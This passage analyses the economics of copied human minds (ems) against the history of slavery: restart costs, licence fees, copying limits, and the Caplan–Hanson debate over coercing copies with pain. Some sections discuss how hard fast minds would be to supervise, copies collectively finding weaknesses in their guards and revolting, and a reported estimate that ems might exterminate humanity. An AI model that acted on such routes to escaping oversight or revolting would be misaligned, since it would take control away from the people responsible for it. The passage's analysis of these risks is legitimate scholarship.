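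But a snapshot records the copy's tiredness along with its knowledge. To get a worker who is both briefed and rested, the owner has to let one copy sleep before saving it. Suppose the briefing takes four hours and the sleep takes eight, and the computer could otherwise have produced 100 units an hour. The owner then gives up 1,200 units of output to make the new save. That is 12 units per copy if a hundred copies start from it, but the full 1,200 if only one copy will ever need the briefing. Experience therefore protects an emulation with a unique task much better than it protects one of a hundred doing the same thing.

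It would also matter whether owners could merge copies. Without merging, an owner whose thousand copies each spent a day with a different client could save them all, but could not combine what they learned into one worker. To go on using all of it, the owner would have to keep running a thousand copies or have each of them write notes for a successor. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group suggested folding the memories of an unwanted copy into a similar one instead of deleting it, but did not know whether this was feasible. Merging would lower the owner's restart cost and so remove one of the few reasons to keep a particular copy going, even though it might seem kinder than deletion. Hanson's 1994 article treats merging as a technology that would end the era of uploads, his earlier word for ems.

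Valuable experience might protect only a few copies. Bostrom imagines that employers would put some emulations on a learning track, where they would run for years with proper rest and good coaching. The best of them would become templates for millions of copies a day. If better coaching made a template 1 percent more productive and a million copies were running, the improvement would be worth as much as ten thousand extra workers. An owner would have good reason to look after the template, but almost none to look after a copy that was due to end that afternoon. Similarly, Shulman expects that owners would try different training methods on thousands of copies, build the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest.

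No planter could separate a worker's skills from the worker in this way. When an experienced sugar boiler died, his knowledge of the work was lost unless he had taught someone else.

### When would a licence fee protect a copy?

Good emulations might be expensive to use even though they were cheap to copy. Hanson compares them to software. Whoever paid for the training would charge far more than the cost of making another copy, and families of copies might agree to limit their numbers to keep the price up.

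A high price protects a copy only if the user must pay it again for each replacement. In the worked example, suppose a restart itself costs 40 units and the licence holder charges another 360 for every copy started. Replacing a copy then costs the user 400, so the user will work each one at the steady pace for fifteen hours. If the user instead pays once for unlimited copies, or pays by the hour, replacing a copy still costs 40, however high the fee, and the user will go on driving copies hard for four hours and then ending them. An hourly fee gives the user no more reason to spare a copy than rent gave those who leased Tennessee's convicts.

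The licence holder would probably prefer the hourly fee. With the charge of 360 per copy, the licence holder receives an average of 24 units an hour and the user keeps 64. If they agreed on 30 units an hour instead, the user would go back to driving copies in four-hour runs and keep 70 of the 100 units, so both would earn more. In ordinary bargaining, they would be unlikely to agree on a fee that protected copies, unless the law required it or the licence holder cared what happened to the copies.

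Other copies of the same person might care if one was worn out or deleted. Hanson expects all the copies of one person to form a clan that would negotiate for its members. A clan could charge users for every copy they ended early, or refuse to supply users who drove copies too hard. This would work only if the clan controlled the supply of its copies. Hanson also expects most clans to accept short-lived copies as a normal way to work.

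A thief who could copy a mind without paying the fee would have only the restart cost to consider when a copy was worn out or deleted. Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. Shulman thinks the temptation to pirate emulations would be greater than for any software today, because emulated labour would be a much larger share of business costs.

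### Limits on copying

Governments could raise the cost of replacing a copy by limiting how many copies an owner may start in a year. Each start would use up a permit that the owner could have used later or, if the law allowed it, sold. A limit on how many copies an owner may run at once would not have this effect, because ending one copy would free its place for the next. The British and American Acts of 1807 similarly stopped new arrivals rather than limiting how many people an owner could hold.

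The law would also have to treat a reset as a new start. Otherwise an owner could return the same copy to its morning state every four hours and never officially replace it.

In the worked example, a permit worth a little over 36 units would raise the restart cost from 40 to above 76, enough to make driving unprofitable. But the owner would still end each copy after about nine hours. Sleep would become more profitable than replacement only if the permit were worth more than about 433 units.

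Few published proposals aim to make an owner lose more when a copy is worn out or deleted. In a 1994 article, Hanson recommends taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them, so that governments could compensate people whose wages fell. Such a tax would also protect copies if owners paid it each time they started one, rather than annually for each running copy, though that was not his purpose. He notes that if every copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

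A participant in the reading group proposed treating a person and all their copies as one "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and responsibility for supporting its own members. Copies could leave and form new units, but only up to a yearly quota based on how fast the economy had grown. This would slow the growth in the number of independent citizens. A unit could still end and restart its own members freely. Another participant objected that if units could kill their members without penalty, it would be hard to stop units from abusing them.

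In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that governments regulate the reproduction of digital minds so that nobody creates minds that would not have adequately good lives. They also propose that nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. But they do not think consent is enough, because an owner could design a mind to agree, or make huge numbers of copies of one unusually compliant person.

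Any of these rules would be hard to enforce. A company could hide a hundred copies on a private computer far more easily than a planter could hide a hundred people from a colonial registrar. Hanson thinks limits on copying would need strong worldwide coordination and surveillance, and he expects businesses to use hidden copies to evade even a minimum wage. Shulman adds that if economies were doubling every few weeks, a country that restricted copying might quickly fall behind one that did not. Small violations would also matter more than in the slave trade. A smuggler who landed one captive supplied one worker, but copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector, as Hanson observes in *The Future of Slavery*.

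Bostrom and Shulman therefore want society to be able to monitor any computer that could hold a digital mind, including private ones. To protect the owner's privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind with full access. It would report only whether it found a crime, then discard its memories of the inspection. The same inspections could enforce rules about how owners treat copies, regardless of what a replacement costs. Inspectors seem to have protected state convicts in Alabama's mines in a similar way.

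## Would owners of copied minds use pain and exhaustion?

An owner who can restart a copy cheaply has little reason to run it to exhaustion, because a fresh copy does more work than a tired one. But the owner might still use pain, or the threat of it, to get more work out of a copy. In 2016 two economists at George Mason University, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, argued about this on their blogs after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Both appealed to the history of slavery, so parts of their arguments can be tested against the plantation record.

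### Caplan's argument

Hanson writes in his book that emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness. He also infers from how rarely employers use pain that it must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs. Caplan replied in June 2016 that employers avoid pain because free workers would quit. An enslaved emulation could not quit, so its owner could threaten it with hunger, exhaustion, pain and sickness, and would carry out some threats to make the rest believable.

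In July Caplan argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy, and a profit-seeking owner would choose docile ones. The only selfish reason left for treating workers well would be that an owner cannot tell how much each of them is able to do. Copying would remove that reason, because the owner could run a few dozen test copies under threat of death, measure how much each one produced, and then threaten every later copy with "horrible pain" for doing less. Caplan concluded that most emulations would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

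Caplan's most original point is that owners who did not know what their workers could do had to offer some rewards as well as threats. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the ninetieth percentile of output would have had to kill nine tenths of his workers. Caplan thinks the need for rewards explains why artisans and enslaved people in cities fared better than field hands.

### Hanson's reply

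Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* describes several ways owners have controlled people. Under what he calls full control, the owner dictates each action and enforces it with pain, as in rowing a galley or picking cotton. When a job needed judgement, or the worker could easily escape or do damage, owners more often let the worker decide the details and keep some of the earnings, and they seldom used pain. Other owners took a fixed payment or a share of income, or sold people their freedom.

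Hanson expects most jobs for emulations to be complex, so full control would suit only a few of them. In the other jobs, he thinks slavery would hurt motivation and earn an owner little more than ordinary debt would. A reader commented under his post that near-subsistence wages would also leave slave owners little profit. But Hanson grants that copies of one productive enslaved mind could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

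He also says that high interest rates historically made it unprofitable to raise children and encouraged owners to work people to death. Distant ownership had a similar effect, because local managers cared mostly about immediate production. The American South was unusual, in his account, because interest rates were low, peace lasted a long time and the law banned slave imports.

### Do his conditions explain who survived?

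By about 1710, births already exceeded deaths among enslaved people in Virginia and Maryland, so the import ban came too late to have started the growth of the American enslaved population. At most, it gave owners a stronger reason to keep that growth going.

Hanson's three conditions cannot explain why enslaved populations fared so differently under sugar planters in Louisiana and cotton planters. Both groups of planters had the same peace, were subject to the same ban and presumably borrowed at similar rates. Yet Tadman estimates that deaths reduced the enslaved population of the sugar parishes by 13 percent in the 1850s, while the country's enslaved population grew by 23 percent. The two groups did differ in how much an extra hour of work was worth.

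Distant ownership has better support. Jamaican overseers and the managers of Soviet camps both answered for output and did not pay for the dead.

Hanson gives no figures for interest rates, but he expects an economy of emulations to double in size every month. If interest rates rose to match, an owner would care very little about anything a month away, and by Hanson's reasoning that should encourage him to use workers up. How much of an emulation's career fits into a month depends on how fast it runs. At a thousand times human speed, a month is about eighty-three years of an emulation's experience. Doubling over eighty-three years is growth of less than 1 percent a year, far below the 8 to 10 percent that southern owners earned on enslaved people. An owner would therefore have good reason to think about the later career of a fast emulation, but hardly any to think about that of one running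 at human speed. Even with a fast emulation, he could undo the damage by restoring a saved state, unless the emulation had since learned something worth keeping.

Hanson also argues that slaves have usually been a minority, and puts them at about 10 percent of the population in the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen points out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the share actually ranged from about 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. In Jamaica, enslaved people made up nearly nine tenths of the population in the late eighteenth century, so an economy that ran mostly on slaves would not be new.

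### What pain can get out of a worker

Fenoaltea provides the best support for Hanson's claim about complex work. In his model, pain is much more effective in jobs that mainly require effort than in jobs that mainly require care. In colonial Potosí, for example, unfree miners carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. In the Colombian Chocó, where miners had to separate gold from gravel carefully, enslaved miners gained their freedom unusually often.

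Angry or frightened workers can also ruin what they work with. Fenoaltea estimates that in 1860 an enslaved southerner worked with only about $200 worth of property that rough handling could damage, a quarter of the average price of a slave. In a Roman vineyard, one enslaved worker tended vines and other improvements worth about five times the worker's own price. An emulation that wrote software or managed a company's accounts could do far more damage than either, and the owner might not find it for years.

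Caplan's main counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. The case shows that people can do complex work under threat of death. But the threat may not have improved their work, since Soviet spies had obtained the design of an American bomb and the government rewarded its leading scientists with houses, cars and prizes.

Economic theory partly supports Caplan. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model (*The Economics of Labor Coercion*, 2011), force makes people work harder but always lowers total welfare, and employers use less of it on workers with better alternatives. An emulation with no legal right to leave would have no alternative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that force is more workable in industries where workers need not invest in a particular employer, for instance by learning its customers' habits. Copying would create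 more such industries, because an owner could reward one emulation for learning the job, save it, and use force on the copies, which would already know everything they needed.

The short tasks that Hanson expects most emulations to do also make pain more practical than he suggests. Even a hard task can be easy to check, particularly when a thousand identical copies have just done the same one. A copy that slacked off would then stand out as clearly as a cotton picker with a half-empty sack. Pain would still work badly where nobody could judge the result quickly, as with legal advice or a long research project.

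Both men mostly assume that owners use pain to raise output. Hanson writes in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that he came to doubt this about the American South after reading a collection of planters' advice to one another. Most of the threats in the collection enforced rules about when people slept, whom they married, where they went or how they washed. Owners tended to demand similar hours from everyone of the same age, sex and health, instead of pressing the most able for more. Hanson suspects that many of the rules were really displays of dominance.

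Planters who published advice had reason to present themselves as orderly, and Jamaican drivers certainly beat people for falling behind in the cane holes. But if he is even partly right, a calculation of profit will underestimate how much owners hurt people. Hanson hopes that competition would eliminate such waste, but abusing a copy would cost its owner very little. A planter who crippled a field hand in a rage lost hundreds of dollars, whereas someone who tormented a copy would lose a few hours of computer time.

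### How much could test copies reveal?

In Barzel's view, owners set uniform tasks that could kill the weakest because they were uncertain about people's abilities. Copying would remove that uncertainty, since identical copies would be equally able and if one could finish a task, the others could too.

Some copies would still be luckier than others, though. Suppose an owner tests thirty-six copies on a job, and their results differ only by chance. Any later copy is as likely as each of the thirty-six to do worst. If the owner demands as much as the worst test copy produced, 1 later copy in 37 will fall short however hard it tries, and if he demands as much as the best one produced, 36 in 37 will. A sensible owner would set the standard near the lower of these, because punishing copies for bad luck gives them no reason to work harder. Even at the lower standard, an owner who ran a million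 copies a day would punish about 27,000 of them daily for bad luck.

The method also requires a job that recurs. If a client needs one contract drafted, the thirty-six test copies will already have drafted it thirty-six times, and the owner will have no work left on which to use the results. If a million copies repeat a task, the tests would add almost nothing to the total cost. Pain is therefore most practical in repetitive jobs, where a copy also has the least experience worth protecting.

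### Would owners choose docile minds?

Caplan thinks docile workers are more profitable because their owners need not spend anything on torturing and scaring them into obedience. He points to the "breakers" to whom owners sent slaves who rebelled. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would make slavery a poor bargain. If rebellions were rare, he argues, owners would care more about other qualities. He adds that the most productive workers today do not seem docile.

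Hanson is probably right that owners would not breed out personality altogether, but he leaves out how easily an owner could select a mind to copy. A planter who wanted a docile workforce had to break one person at a time, whereas an owner of emulations would have to find only one suitable person to copy. Preventing even rare rebellions might justify that search if the chosen mind was otherwise as good as its rivals. Hanson also reports in his review that southerners paid more for someone guaranteed against sickness and running away, which hints that buyers valued obedience.

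However, the better an owner was at choosing docile minds, the less torture there would be, because an emulation that willingly did as it was told would not need threats. Caplan's scenario combines docility with pain, but an owner who had succeeded in choosing docile minds would have little use for pain beyond the original tests.

The person whose brain is copied might also have some say. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That would give companies a reason to make generous promises, but a dead volunteer could not enforce them for later copies. Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change after the first scans. A stolen copy would have no promise to rely on, and Hanson writes in his book's outline that most emulations would fear theft because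 it could lead to torture and slavery.

### Which plantation conditions have a counterpart in software?

Most of what made the Caribbean deadlier than the United States would not apply to emulations. By the earlier estimate, missing children and seasoning account for about 70 percent of the gap in natural increase between late eighteenth-century Jamaica and the United States. Emulations would not catch tropical fevers, and their owners would not depend on births, so a shortage of women or the effect of overwork on pregnancy would not matter. Only the remaining 30 percent, the extra deaths among seasoned adults, is relevant to emulations, and hunger and disease caused some of those deaths too.

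Planters also saved money by giving enslaved people less food. Starving an emulation would save nothing, because its body and meals would be simulated. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson as writing that emulations in virtual reality will "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain". Owners could certainly spare them all three. An emulation would go hungry only if somebody chose to make it hungry, so neglect would cause much less suffering than it did in Jamaica, and nearly all the remaining hunger would be punishment.

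An owner of emulations would be as unwilling to leave a computer idle as a Louisiana planter was to stop his mill during the boiling season. The planter had only the workers on his estate, so they had to keep to the mill's schedule, but the owner of the emulations could replace a tired copy with a rested one. A copy would face similar demands only if it alone knew the job and the deadline was close. For example, an emulated lawyer in the middle of a trial might have to work through the night, because a copy saved last week would not have heard the witnesses.

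Someone who rents copies by the hour and must meet a target would have the same reason to overwork them as an overseer paid a share of the crop. Hanson notes that southern owners could see a good harvest more easily than the long-run harm to the people who brought it in. Software could record a copy's distress minute by minute, which planters could not do for the people they enslaved. But the records would help the copy only if its owner read them and had a reason to act on them. If the copy was due to end that afternoon, the owner would have no long-run value to protect.

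### Minds too fast to supervise

In a comment under Caplan's July post, Peter McCluskey doubted that humans could keep track of what emulations were doing. He estimated that if an owner checked each worker once a day, an ordinary emulation would live through three or four years between checks, about as long as some of the longest sea voyages of past centuries. A top manager, who would run even faster, might live through millennia. McCluskey expected companies under close human control to be too slow to compete with those that gave their emulated managers more freedom. He also expected emulated managers to treat their workers with empathy, as human managers do.

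Plantation history is discouraging on both counts. The Barhams in England saw a list of their Jamaican workers once a year, but this did not loosen slavery on their Mesopotamia plantation, because the overseers there had their own reasons to enforce it. The drivers who beat people for falling behind in the cane fields were usually enslaved themselves, so sharing the workers' status did not make supervisors gentle.

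An owner could also get around the problem in other ways. Most short-lived copies would finish within seconds of human time, and the owner could take his time checking a sample of their work while nothing else ran. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so he could also run a thousand copies at human speed for about the price of one running a thousand times faster. Another program could monitor the fast copies continuously. McCluskey's objection is strongest for emulations with long careers and broad discretion, whom owners would also have the most reason to treat well.

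Copies might be harder to control as a group than enslaved people were. They would share one temperament and the same memories up to the moment the original mind was saved, so a grievance that made one refuse to work could make thousands refuse at once, without conspiring. If one copy discovered a weakness in the guards, the others would probably think of it too. The owner could test some copies first, but if 8 percent of copies would refuse an order, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of thirty-six test copies would refuse it. Tests also can't detect a grievance that arises only after the copies start work.

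An owner who noticed a revolt in time could delete the rebels and restart from an earlier save. After a public debate with Hanson, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson accepted a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30 percent. Caplan thinks a revolt is unlikely because he expects emulations to be docile. Anyone who takes the risk as seriously as Hanson does has a selfish reason not to give millions of fast minds the same grievance.

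### If the copies can suffer

Caplan does not think emulations would be conscious. He thinks they would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder", and that his scenario would be wonderful, with humans rich and safe.

Caplan's economic prediction does not depend on whether the copies are conscious. An accurate emulation would respond to threats as the original person would, whether or not it felt anything, so the owner's calculation would be the same. But if Caplan is wrong and the copies are conscious, the few dozen test copies are people under threat of death, and the later quotas are torture on a scale that no plantation could have reached. Because the copies would scream whether or not they felt pain, the owner would have no easy way to find out if they were conscious.

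Many specialists think Caplan could be wrong. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* favoured the view that a computer could in principle have experiences, and brain emulation was among the routes they mentioned. Their view makes Caplan's confidence a poor basis for running the experiment, though it doesn't show that any particular emulation would be conscious.

Public opinion might not protect copied minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that if people dislike the idea of AI persons, companies may design AI workers to look inhuman and even exaggerate their mechanical side. That would make any suffering easier to ignore. The same work raises the possibility that specialised tools with little sign of personality will do most cognitive labour, in which case there would be fewer minds to mistreat. Even wide agreement that copied minds were persons might not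 free them, since planters knew that the people they bought were human.

Recent work on digital minds is mostly about what owners would owe them, and less about what would be profitable. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a digital mind much like a normal human. Her makers constantly watch her without telling her, and plan for members of her kind to be sold or rented for their labour. A human in her place would be entitled to pay and to a choice. The paper also argues that her consent would count for little if her makers had obtained it by deceiving her and reshaping her mind. The same objection applies to Caplan's docile copies if their owners trained them to be docile, but less clearly if the original person was already docile.

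*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) agrees with Caplan that digital people would have no legal protection by default. It proposes that they might have a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and that the law might forbid reloading a copy that had objected to being reloaded. It also suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to say what they want and to refuse tasks for good reasons. Under these rules, an owner could no longer discard a test copy that protested and start again from the same save, but the rules would do less to protect a mind chosen because it never protests.

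*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) instead proposes keeping some conscious AI systems as property for a transitional period, with welfare protections that at one level resemble those for animals. The Caribbean colonies tried something similar with their amelioration laws, but adult death rates in the registers show little sign that the laws worked. Regular inspections seem to have done more for the state convicts in Alabama's mines.
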